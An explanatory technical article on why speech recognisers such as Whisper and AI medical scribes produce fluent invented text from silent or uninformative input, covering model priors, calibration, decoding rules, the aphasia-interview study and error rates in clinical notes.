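# Why AI models produce fluent text when their input contains no information

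## What it means for an input to carry no signal

Many AI models turn an input into text, such as a recording into a transcript, a photograph into a caption, or a question into an answer. They usually return text even when the input contains no information to base it on. For example, Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, can return the grammatical, correctly punctuated sentence "Thank you." for a recording of an empty room, although nobody spoke. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran a version of Whisper on 42 clips of faint room noise. It output words for 26 of them and other text, such as a single full stop, for the remaining 16.

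Most papers call such cases *hallucination*, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define as fluent text that is factually wrong or that external evidence does not support. This definition covers two faults, and text can have one without the other. An accurate summary of a mistaken news article repeats the article's errors, so it is false but supported. A guessed birthday is unsupported even when it happens to be right, as about one guess in 365 will be. The narrower term *invented text* means output that nothing in the input supports, whether or not it is true. *Grounding* is the degree to which the input, rather than language patterns the model learned in training, determines the output. Some writers prefer the term *confabulation*, which clinicians use for a false account given without intent to deceive.

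### How a conditional generator writes

A conditional generator assigns probabilities to possible outputs y, given an input x. It does not pick a whole transcript at once. It writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another, and each new token depends both on the input and on the tokens already written. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

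p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The model ends its text with a special token, so an empty transcript is an ordinary output in which that token comes first. To produce one, the model has to select the end token over every sentence it could begin instead.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, which consists of two networks. The encoder takes up to thirty seconds of sound, represented as a chart of how much energy each pitch has at each moment, and converts it into a large array of numbers. The decoder then writes the text. The numbers a network computes between input and output are its *activations*. Components called *attention heads* move information between positions. Each head assigns a weight to every position within its reach and passes on a weighted mixture of the information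 there. Some of the decoder's heads use the encoder's activations, which are computed from the sound, and others use the tokens already written. Most chat models have only a decoder, which processes the prompt and the answer as one long sequence.

Radford and colleagues describe Whisper's decoder as "an audio-conditional language model" because it predicts text, with sound as additional evidence. In Whisper's model card, OpenAI suggests that the model invents words because it mixes predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. Whisper has a token that means nobody is speaking, but, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out, the same decoder produces both that token and the transcript, with no independent check between them.

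Researchers can also examine a model's activations directly by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from them. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that a simple linear classifier can detect information about upcoming hallucinations in the activations of Whisper's encoder, more clearly in the deeper layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the decoder uses it.

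The choice of each token depends on the decoding method as well as the model's probabilities. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. To apply a *temperature* T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one before sampling. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token, and T = 0 by convention means greedy decoding.

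### What remains when the input drops out

Let x be a recording and y its transcript. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y) / p(x)

The fraction measures how much better x fits this transcript than it fits transcripts in general. If a stretch of hum is equally likely to accompany any transcript, the fraction equals 1 and p(y | x) equals p(y). This is the *prior*, the distribution of text the model would produce if the input carried no information. In principle, one could compute it by averaging p(y | x) over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs.

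A model with no evidence still produces fluent text, rather than gibberish or a mix of every possible output, because each token also depends on the tokens before it. Removing x from every factor in the product formula leaves those dependencies in place: p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂), and so on. After "thank", the token "you" remains very likely whether or not there is any sound. The model learns spelling, grammar and stock phrases through these dependencies, so if it learned from human text, its prior alone produces fluent text. Consistent with this, Kwon and Zou (2026) found in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* that language models with near-empty prompts write about recognisable subjects, and that the most common subjects differ between model families.

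The same comparison gives a rough measure of grounding. Van der Poel and colleagues calculate log p(y | x) − log p(y) for each token, which is zero when the input does not change the token's probability. To study when a summariser starts to invent, they examined 500 summaries of BBC articles in which annotators had marked unsupported passages. Average entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, was higher at the first unsupported token than at supported ones (4.20 against 3.69 for one model and 3.12 against 2.39 for another). This correlation fits the idea that an uncertain model falls back on text that is common in general, but does not prove it.

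Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, come closer to the mechanism. They showed that a language model's next-token probabilities approximately split into two factors:

p(token | context) ∝ (frequency of the token in training text)^λ × (evidence from the context)

The exponent λ measures how heavily the model relies on token frequency alone. It is small after "In the Louvre, we can find the" and larger after "In this world, we can find the". Averaged over 200 encyclopedia passages, λ starts high and falls as coherent text accumulates. Shuffling a passage's tokens kept λ high throughout, and splicing two unrelated articles together made it jump at the join and then fall again, so the decline comes from information rather than length. Token frequency is only the simplest part of the model's prior. On its own, it would produce strings of commas and words like "the".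 Producing a sentence also requires the prior's dependence on earlier tokens.

Networks that don't generate text show a related tendency. In the experiments in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. That constant was often close to the best single answer a network could give while ignoring its input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that a plausible default "causes less suspicion than a visibly diverging ramp". A polite sentence in a transcript is also a plausible default that arouses little suspicion.

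### One hundred silent clips

A silent recording is fully informative to a human listener, who knows that the correct transcript is empty. It leaves a model's output undetermined only if silence was paired with words in training. The relevant prior is therefore the distribution of text paired with silence, which may be quite different from the average over all recordings.

Suppose a transcription model's training data include 100 silent clips that the model cannot tell apart. Forty have an empty transcript. Forty-five have "thank you", perhaps because a caption ran on after the speaker had stopped. Fifteen have other phrases, each beginning with a different word. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the transcript in the data. The model gets the lowest average penalty on these clips by matching the proportions, giving a probability of 0.40 to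 the empty transcript, 0.45 to "thank you", and 0.01 to each of the other phrases. A model that put all its probability on the empty transcript would incur an infinite penalty on the other sixty clips.

Given a new silent clip, this model always writes "thank you" under greedy decoding, because "thank" has a probability of 0.45 and the end token 0.40. Sampling at temperature 1 produces text 60% of the time. The table also shows what would happen if six of the "thank you" labels were corrected to empty ones, leaving 46 empty, 39 "thank you" and 15 others.

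| Decoding | Silent clips with invented text, original labels | After correcting six labels |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 56% | 42% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 60% | 54% |

Changing six labels in a hundred takes greedy decoding from always inventing content to never doing so, even though the underlying probabilities barely change. With the original labels, halving the temperature slightly lowers the invention rate by suppressing rare phrases, but setting the temperature to zero raises the rate to 100%.

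This model is perfectly calibrated to its data. *Calibration* is agreement between the probability a model gives an answer and how often such answers are right. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) compares it to a forecaster whose "30% rain" days are rainy about 30% of the time. If the training transcripts are the standard, "thank you" is right for 45 clips in a hundred, which matches the model's probability of 0.45. Judged against the sound, "thank you" is never right, yet the model still gives it 0.45. A model calibrated to its training data therefore reproduces the errors in that data. Its output can also hide its uncertainty: the model gave silence a 40% chance, but a reader sees only "thank you" because greedy decoding discarded the probabilities.

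Bad labels can cause this result, but it can also occur with clean data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) derived lower bounds on the rate of false statements under idealised conditions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument, showing that even with error-free training text, the usual training objective pushes a model towards calibration, and a calibrated model must assign some probability to false statements about facts that follow no pattern, such as obscure birthdays. They note that a model can avoid error by answering a fixed list of questions and otherwise returning "I don't know". Such a model would not be calibrated in their sense.

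The hundred clips isolate a mechanism and do not estimate Whisper's real proportions. Radford and colleagues did train Whisper on audio without speech, though at a reduced rate, and taught it to mark that audio with the no-speech token. The closest thing to a real test comes from language models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, further trained the language model Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. Correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for questions within the model's knowledge, but the researchers split them evenly between B and C for questions beyond it. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. A second model, trained on unfamiliar questions with evenly spread answers, moved towards an even spread over all four letters.

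In a companion experiment on trivia, the researchers labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of labels was unrelated to familiarity, so was the model's use of the reply. At least in these tests, a model's default reply depends on the answers paired with its least familiar training examples. This makes the default easier to change than a prior over all human text would be.

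### Four situations in which information is missing

The silent clip is an *empty input*, for which a transcriber should output nothing. A chat model given a blank prompt has no correct output, and it is doubtful that anything it writes counts as wrong, since nobody asked it anything.

If a user asks what a chest scan shows but forgets to attach it, the *input is presupposed but absent*. The question still carries a lot of signal, because it sets the genre, the vocabulary and the likely findings. Without the scan, the model samples from p(answer | question), which is much narrower than p(answer), so the text is more convincing than text generated with no question at all. The model should point out that the scan is missing.

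An input can also contain information but not the answer. Early versions of Whisper added speakers' names to their transcripts, and these guesses were plausible but nearly always wrong. Radford and colleagues attributed this to the training transcripts, which often included speakers' names even though thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal them. The model could transcribe most of the speech well, but the recording gave it no basis for the names. Brief further training on transcripts without speaker names removed the behaviour. A request for an obscure person's birthday is similar, except that the missing fact should have come from the model's training rather than from the input.

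Finally, a model may be *conditioning mainly on its own output*. The original input may have been informative, but its influence weakens as the text grows. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) shows that the prompt's direct effect on the next token decays with distance. A trait such as the prompt's language therefore persists mainly because the model's earlier words are already in that language. Even so, in runs with one Qwen model, between 4 and 11 of every 32 continuations switched language, mostly to Chinese. Endlessly repeating text may also belong here, and whether it shares a cause with the other three is an open question.

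These situations can also occur together. On long recordings, Whisper's decoder may receive its transcript of the preceding audio as context, so during a silent half-minute its only inputs are the silence and the last sentences it produced.

### Why every remedy has two error rates

*Abstention* means returning nothing, or stating that the information is missing, instead of answering. It is the right response in most of these situations. Abstaining when the input did contain what was needed is an error called a *false rejection*, usually known as over-refusal in models that answer questions. Accepting enough false rejections can eliminate invented text, but it can also make a model useless. Zolkepli gives the example of a transcriber that never writes anything and is therefore perfect on silence.

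So a remedy needs two scores, from two sets of inputs. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, define them for question answering:

abstention rate = abstentions on questions that call for abstention ÷ number of such questions

over-abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions ÷ number of such questions

A model should abstain often on questions that call for abstention and rarely on questions it can answer, but raising the first rate can also raise the second. In one experiment, researchers took the average difference in activations between questions that call for abstention and matched questions that do not, and added it to the activations of a small Qwen model as it ran. In some middle layers, this made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions and questions about fictional things, but also on questions it could have answered.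 Size alone does not solve the problem, since model size had almost no effect on the average score in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that call for abstention.

How much each error matters depends on how often inputs without signal occur. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that ten of 1,000 clips are silent and a recogniser invents text for six of them. A filter that stops all six inventions but wrongly blanks 2% of the spoken clips would also delete about twenty real utterances. On recordings that are mostly silence, the same filter would prevent far more errors than it caused.

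Abstentions must also be counted carefully, because a response can express doubt and then answer anyway. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) separates this partial abstention from full abstention. When the researchers pushed a Qwen 3.5 model towards abstention, it abstained at least partially on 88% of questions, but it abstained without also attempting an answer on only 28%.

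The standard score for speech recognition is the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100%. If a speaker says only "yes" and the transcript reads "yes, thank you for watching", the four added words make the rate 400%. But the rate is a poor way to detect invented text. It is undefined for pure silence, because the number of words spoken is zero, and in a recording of 10,000 words an invented five-word sentence raises it by only 0.05 percentage points.

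## Sentences invented during pauses in recorded interviews

Most recordings contain both speech and silence, so an invented sentence can appear in a transcript that is otherwise accurate. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of this by researchers outside OpenAI. It used the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered as an online service in spring 2023, so its rates describe only that version.

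The recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The interviewees talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, averaging ten seconds.

To find invented sentences without checking every transcript by hand, the researchers ran each segment through Whisper twice, in April and in May. They then manually reviewed the segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more than a human transcriber. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's transcription of the speech itself barely changed between runs, but in April it added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."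 and in May it added an instruction about dipping sticks in egg wash.

This method found invented text in 187 segments and 312 transcripts. Since each segment had two transcripts, Whisper must have invented text both times for 125 segments and only once for the other 62. The team's main figure, 1.4%, is the share of segments with invented text in at least one transcript. The share of transcripts with invented text is 1.2%, or about four per hour of audio.

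Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and the language of video presenters or links to websites in 8%. Some transcripts fell into more than one category. After a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage that included "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people". After "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", it added "Thank you for watching!" Many of the remaining inventions were a few words repeated over and over.

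The mixing bowl continues the subject of bread and butter, as expected from a decoder that also depends on its own earlier words. "Thank you for watching!" is unrelated to Cinderella and looks more like a stock ending learned from video captions. The researchers connected such phrases to news reports that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. This is weak evidence, because the transcripts were for training GPT-4 and the reports do not show that Whisper was trained on YouTube captions.

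The researchers had set the temperature to 0 and were surprised that the invented sentences still varied between runs. They suggested that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling. The variation may have a simpler explanation. The decoding procedure that Radford and colleagues designed for Whisper retries at a higher temperature if the first attempt looks unreliable, so a starting temperature of 0 does not guarantee greedy decoding.

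### Testing whether pauses are the cause

Koenecke and colleagues proposed that Whisper invents sentences during long pauses because it has only background noise to transcribe. People with aphasia often pause for longer, so comparing them with speakers without aphasia was useful. To measure pauses, the team used a *voice activity detector*, a separate program that marks which parts of a recording contain speech. They counted everything else as non-vocal, including speech too faint for the program to detect.

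| Speakers | Segments | Segments with inventions | Average non-vocal share, with inventions | Average non-vocal share, without inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With aphasia | 5,335 | 92 (1.7%) | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Control group | 7,805 | 95 (1.2%) | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| All | 13,140 | 187 (1.4%) | 29% | 26% |

The comparison between groups fits the hypothesis. Segments from people with aphasia were 41% non-vocal on average, against 15% for the control group, and Whisper invented text more often for the aphasia segments. But segments with inventions were only slightly more non-vocal than segments without them (29% against 26%), and most of that gap arises because more of them came from people with aphasia. That group supplied 49% of the segments with inventions and 40% of the others, and weighting the group averages by these proportions accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Within each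 group, the difference is less than two percentage points.

The contrast is larger in seconds than in shares. Segments with inventions had 5.3 non-vocal seconds on average, and the others had 3.5. To separate pauses from other influences, the team fitted a logistic regression to the 10,830 segments for which they had full information about the speaker. This method estimates how each feature changes the odds of an invention (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not) when the other features stay the same. In the preprint, the coefficient for non-vocal time was 0.064 per second. Ten more non-vocal seconds therefore multiply the odds by

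e^(10 × 0.064) = e^0.64 ≈ 1.9

The standard error of 0.015 gives a 95% range of about 1.4 to 2.5. For a segment with the average risk of 1.4%, ten more seconds would raise the risk to about 2.6%. If the estimate is right, pauses make inventions more likely, but Whisper still transcribes most segments with long pauses without any detected invention.

The estimated effect of silence depends on what else the regression includes, because longer segments can contain both more silence and more words. When the team adjusted for the number of words instead of speaking speed, the multiplier for ten seconds of silence fell to about 1.6. In the conference version, Koenecke and colleagues used the non-vocal share of each segment instead of seconds. In that model, moving from the control group's average of 15% to the aphasia group's 41% multiplies the odds by only 1.3, while ten more spoken words multiply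 them by 1.75. The pause hypothesis does not explain the effect of extra words. Part of that effect may come from the detection method, since longer transcripts have more places where two runs can differ.

In a stricter test, reported in an appendix to the preprint, the researchers matched segments from the two groups on speaking speed and non-vocal share, as well as the speakers' age, gender, education and first language. If pauses explained the whole difference between the groups, matching should have removed most of it. Instead, Whisper invented text about three times as often for the speakers with aphasia, in roughly 2% of segments against 0.6%. These rates are based on few inventions, because there were only 2,352 matched segments. Still, something else about aphasic speech probably matters too, perhaps unclear or unfinished words.

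This evidence is observational, because the team did not lengthen any pauses while keeping the speech the same. They also compared whole segments, so the results do not show whether the invented sentences occurred during pauses. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) has some evidence on timing. It describes a modified Whisper that gives accurate start and end times for each word. On the AphasiaBank recordings where the original had failed, the modified version produced no harmful inventions but got stuck in loops on ten. Deleting every token shorter than 50 milliseconds removed this kind of false text from stretches without speech. Nobody can say a word that quickly, so those tokens probably did not match any speech. Experiments on recordings with no speech at all test the role of silence more directly.

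Pauses are also associated with other kinds of transcription error. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on AphasiaBank interviews, using transcripts from October 2023. Every service had a word error rate 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for the control group. The error rate rose by 0.2 points with each extra percentage point of non-vocal time, and was 7 points higher for speakers with aphasia even after adjustment for pauses, noise and other factors. Whisper ranked third of the six for speakers with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and last for those with global aphasia, the most severe. These error rates do not measure how much of the gap between speakers comes from invented text.

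### What the counts miss

Comparing two runs misses any invention that comes out the same both times, which seems especially likely with stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching!" The researchers also left out text in other languages because checking it would have taken too much work. In one such case, Whisper was set to English but wrote a repetitive passage in Chinese that ended with "thanks for watching". The true rate in spring 2023 was therefore probably above 1.4%.

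Koenecke and colleagues also reported that services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI made no comparable errors, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they tested those services only on the 187 segments where Whisper had already failed. If another service also invented text for 1.4% of all segments, but did so independently of Whisper, it would be expected to fail on only two or three of the 187, and would have about a 7% chance of failing on none. The result does show that some recognisers can process these segments without inventing text, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they invent text elsewhere.

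When the researchers ran the 187 segments again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Some improvement was expected, because they had chosen segments that had failed at least once and failures vary between runs. But this variation cannot explain most of the drop, because in spring a segment that failed in one run also failed in the other about 80% of the time, while in December only 6% of the segments failed. Nine of the 12 remaining failures came from speakers with aphasia, but 12 cases are too few to show that the gap between the groups had widened.

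The cause of the improvement is less certain. In the preprint, the team credited a November 2023 update that skips silence. In the published version, they credited that month's updates more generally and noted that they had not used the new silence-skipping setting, so the rerun doesn't show that removing silence fixed the problem. In a separate random sample of 250 segments, one produced an invention in December that had not appeared in spring.

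### From the recording to the medical record

By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, their Associated Press article, notes that OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla estimated that its tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. The tool erased the original audio for what Nabla called "data safety reasons", so nobody could check a transcript against the recording. Nabla said that it was working to reduce invented text and that clinicians had to edit and approve the notes.

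The article's highest rates come from individual users. One researcher found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These figures may be consistent with the 1.4% in *Careless Whisper*, because a meeting is much longer than a ten-second segment. At four affected segments per hour, almost every hour-long recording would contain at least one invention. The article also cites "a recent study" that found 187 inventions in over 13,000 clips, and appears to treat it as separate from Koenecke's work. The study is almost certainly *Careless Whisper*, which Schellmann co-wrote, because the numbers match. The article does not give an invention rate for Nabla's tool or for medical visits.

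Nabla's tool is an *AI scribe*, which drafts a clinical note from a conversation between a clinician and a patient. A scribe typically transcribes the conversation, then uses a language model to select what belongs in the record and rewrite it. *For the record*, a 2026 review, treats these as separate steps because the second requires judging what to leave out. False information can enter at either step, but most scribe studies examine only the finished note.

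There is little evidence about the transcription step. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports occasional inserted text in dictation transcripts from Whisper and from another system, DigitalTCO. This suggests that the problem is not specific to OpenAI, unless DigitalTCO runs on Whisper. Other transcription errors are misrecognized speech rather than invented text. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch clinic where an AI scribe turned the drug name *pantoprazole* into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care".

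Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), who work for Tortus AI, a company that makes AI scribes, studied the second step in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models and found that 1.47% were hallucinated. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If hallucinations occurred independently in 1.47% of sentences, a note of 25 sentences would have a 31% chance of containing at least one.

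Some studies compare scribes with physicians, who also make mistakes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), another study by a vendor, reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. The AI notes were also more thorough and better organised. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital pilot in which physicians judged their own AI-drafted notes. It found that over 80% of the notes had no significant errors, though a small number had errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

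A study by Reddy and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* was less favourable. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that thirty raters, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note, scored eleven AI scribes below human note-takers on every aspect of quality. The Hospitalist reported that in a case of acute back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. These scores also cover thoroughness and usefulness, so a low score does not necessarily mean a scribe invented anything.

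The most detailed evidence about missing information comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some written for the test. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. The same model and one from another developer then reviewed the findings, with instructions to reject any they could reasonably dispute. At least one error remained after this review in 31.3% of notes. Of the confirmed errors, 23% were omissions and 29% were additions.

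Several additions filled gaps in the audio. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, another scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations in which no examination took place.

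Two of the scribes received audio, so their errors could have arisen during transcription or writing. The third received a finished transcript, which rules out transcription errors, yet several of its notes described a patient as female when nobody had stated the patient's sex. This shows that a scribe can invent missing details even without transcription errors. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes left an unknown detail blank or marked it as missing, so we can't tell from their data how often a gap leads to an invention.

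The overall error rate also depends heavily on the reviewing standard. In a sample of the notes, 9.3% of the suspected errors were confirmed under a strict instruction and 79% under a more lenient one. The share of sampled notes found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Clinicians agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they checked to be real errors. The strict standard therefore probably undercounts errors, and rates from studies with different standards are hard to compare.

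It is unclear how often sentences that a recogniser invents during pauses end up in patients' records. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* offers a partial analogy. In simulated visits with a human interpreter, two scribes copied 55% and 60% of the interpreter's errors into their notes. Each copied only one of the four errors in which the interpreter had added something, but four errors are too few to support a general rate. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* lists the link between recognition accuracy and errors in notes as a question for future research. The answer may differ between patients. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, argue that people with speech disorders bear more of the risk from medical scribes, and call for regular audits of scribes already in use, like the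 monitoring of medicines after approval.

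## What Whisper writes when nobody speaks, and why

When a recording contains no speech, every word in its transcript is invented, so invented text is easy to count. For *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such recordings. About 84% were clips from AudioSet, a library of labelled ten-second sounds from YouTube. Another 9,301 were pure silence or computer-generated noise, and the rest came from three other sound libraries. The researchers removed music and anything tagged as speech, singing or another human voice. They set the language to English and the temperature to 0, and otherwise used the default settings of OpenAI's software.

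Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 of the files (40.3%). "Thank you" made up 25% of these outputs, "thanks for watching" made up another 10%, and the ten most common outputs together made up half. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" appeared about 650 times. But there were 41,231 different outputs, and all but 1,270 of them appeared only once.

Some of these outputs may reflect real sounds. "Meow" appeared nearly 600 times, presumably often because the recording contained a cat. In a smaller test on 8,272 AudioSet clips, the type of sound made only a moderate difference to how often Whisper produced text, from 31% of clips for environmental and background sounds to 49% for sounds of ambiguous origin. Animal sounds led to loops about twice as often as other sounds, often with words such as "woof".

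Clip length had a larger effect. The researchers cropped or repeated the sound in 200 of the files to make versions of fixed lengths. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. At one and thirty seconds, about 84% of the outputs were among the thirty most common ones, against 47% at the lengths in between. OpenAI's software pads shorter clips with silence to thirty seconds, so a one-second version is almost all silence and a thirty-second version is all noise. Perhaps Whisper is more likely to write stock phrases when the whole half-minute is nearly uniform, but the experiment did not test this. The rates also depend on the sample. At their original lengths, the 200 files produced text 70.5% of the time, far more often than the full collection. The 8,272 AudioSet clips were all ten seconds long, and about 41% of them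 produced text, compared with 11.6% of the ten-second versions of the 200 files.

Barański and colleagues also ran an experiment that the AphasiaBank study lacked, keeping the speech the same and lengthening only the silence around it. They took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly, averaging ten seconds, and added other sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides. They counted a transcript as a failure if it contained a loop or a phrase from a list of known inventions. The failure rate was 0.3% with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. Pure silence caused failures in 17.1% of files, compared with 21.1% for other sounds over the same range of lengths. Extra silence can therefore cause inventions by itself, at least before or after speech, since the researchers did not insert any between words.

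Loops appeared in 80% of the failures on noise and 34% of those on silence, while 68% of the failures on silence involved a listed phrase. The list leaves out everyday phrases such as "thank you", so the true failure rates are probably higher, especially for silence. Failures were much more common in files longer than thirty seconds, which Whisper has to process in more than one piece. A later piece may contain no speech, and the decoder's earlier text can then keep a loop going.

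Loops also depend on the Whisper version. Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase repeats a known number of times. Large-v3 wrote no more repeats than the clip contained in 95% of them. The turbo version wrote at least 18 times too many in its worst 5%.

### Where the stock phrases come from

"Subtitles by the Amara.org community" appeared more than 500 times in the large test. This line credits volunteer subtitlers and appears on screen, but is hardly ever spoken. Whisper writes similar credits in other languages, and Healy's *The Sound of Silence* quotes users who reported them to OpenAI. Given complete silence with the language set to Arabic, Whisper wrote a line that means "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, one user got "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", which credits the broadcaster ZDF with the subtitles. Romanian transcripts ended with a reminder to like and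 subscribe.

One of these users suggested that subtitlers often put their credits at the end of a video, over music, applause or silence. This fits how Radford and colleagues prepared the training data. They collected audio with transcripts from the internet, cut it into thirty-second segments, and paired each segment with the transcript text from those thirty seconds. If a credit was on screen during the closing music, the music became a training example with the credit as its correct transcript. The team looked for poorly aligned transcripts and removed many. But it searched by source, starting with large sources that had high error rates, so a credit at the end of otherwise accurate subtitles could easily have survived.

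OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot count these segments. The translator credits are still better evidence that the phrases came from subtitles than "thanks for watching", which video presenters do say aloud. General knowledge of Arabic would not lead a model to one particular translator's name, so the name must have been in the training transcripts, probably many times and with little or no speech in the audio. The credits do not show that the subtitles came from any one website.

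### From a silent half-minute to a sentence

Whisper always processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. The software that OpenAI (2022) released with the model pads shorter clips with digital silence and slides a 30-second window along longer ones. A 2-second clip of hum therefore reaches the encoder with 28 seconds of silence added.

The decoder starts from a token that marks the beginning of a transcript. In the training format that Radford and colleagues describe, the correct next token was one for the language if the segment contained speech, and the no-speech token if it did not. A token for the task, either transcription or translation, followed the language token, and the text came after that.

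In use, the software always inserts a language token and a task token, even when the decoder gives the no-speech token a high probability at the language token's position. The software records this probability, called the *no-speech probability*, but bans the no-speech token from the transcript. Whisper therefore cannot write that nobody is speaking, and the decoder has to continue from tokens that indicated speech in training.

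In the earlier example of 100 silent clips, suppose that Whisper's format gives the 40 clips with an empty transcript only the no-speech token. The other 60, including the 45 with "thank you", get a language token followed by their text. The model therefore learns what to write after silence and a language token only from those 60. After the language token, "thank you" has a probability of 45/60, or 0.75, and an empty transcript has a probability of zero. Adding 500 correctly labelled silent clips raises the no-speech probability from 0.40 to 0.90 but leaves "thank you" at 0.75. Real training data are messier, but a model can in principle recognise silence well and still give a high probability to a sentence nobody spoke.

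Another default rule makes empty transcripts less likely by preventing the end token from coming first. When timestamps are on, which is also the default, the decoder can still output a time marker and then stop. Without timestamps, it has to output some text, even if only a full stop. The rule can also make the text look more certain than it was, because the software measures confidence after removing the banned tokens. If the end token had a probability of 0.90 and "thank" had 0.08, removing the end token would raise "thank" to 0.80.

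Only after the decoder has finished does the software check for silence. It discards the text if both of these conditions hold:

no-speech probability > 0.6

average log-probability < −1

The average log-probability is the mean of the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. An average of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1), or about 0.37, per token. Radford and colleagues required both conditions because the no-speech probability alone did not identify silence reliably enough. Adding this rule lowered the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. OpenAI's *Bugfix*, a later correction to the code, confirms that a segment counts as silent only if the log-probability is too low, not merely because the text is too repetitive.

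The second condition protects real speech when the no-speech probability is wrong. It also protects any invention that the decoder writes with confidence. In the example with 500 extra clips, the no-speech probability of 0.90 meets the first condition. The text consists of "thank", "you" and the end token, with probabilities of 0.75, 1 and 1, so its average log-probability is

(ln 0.75 + ln 1 + ln 1) / 3 ≈ −0.10

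This is well above −1, so the software keeps the text. Only the first token of a stock phrase is really uncertain, and each predictable token after it brings the average log probability closer to zero. The software would therefore discard "thank you" only if the probability of "thank" were below e^(−3), or about 5%. For a credit line of nine tokens and an end token, the first token's probability would have to be below e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

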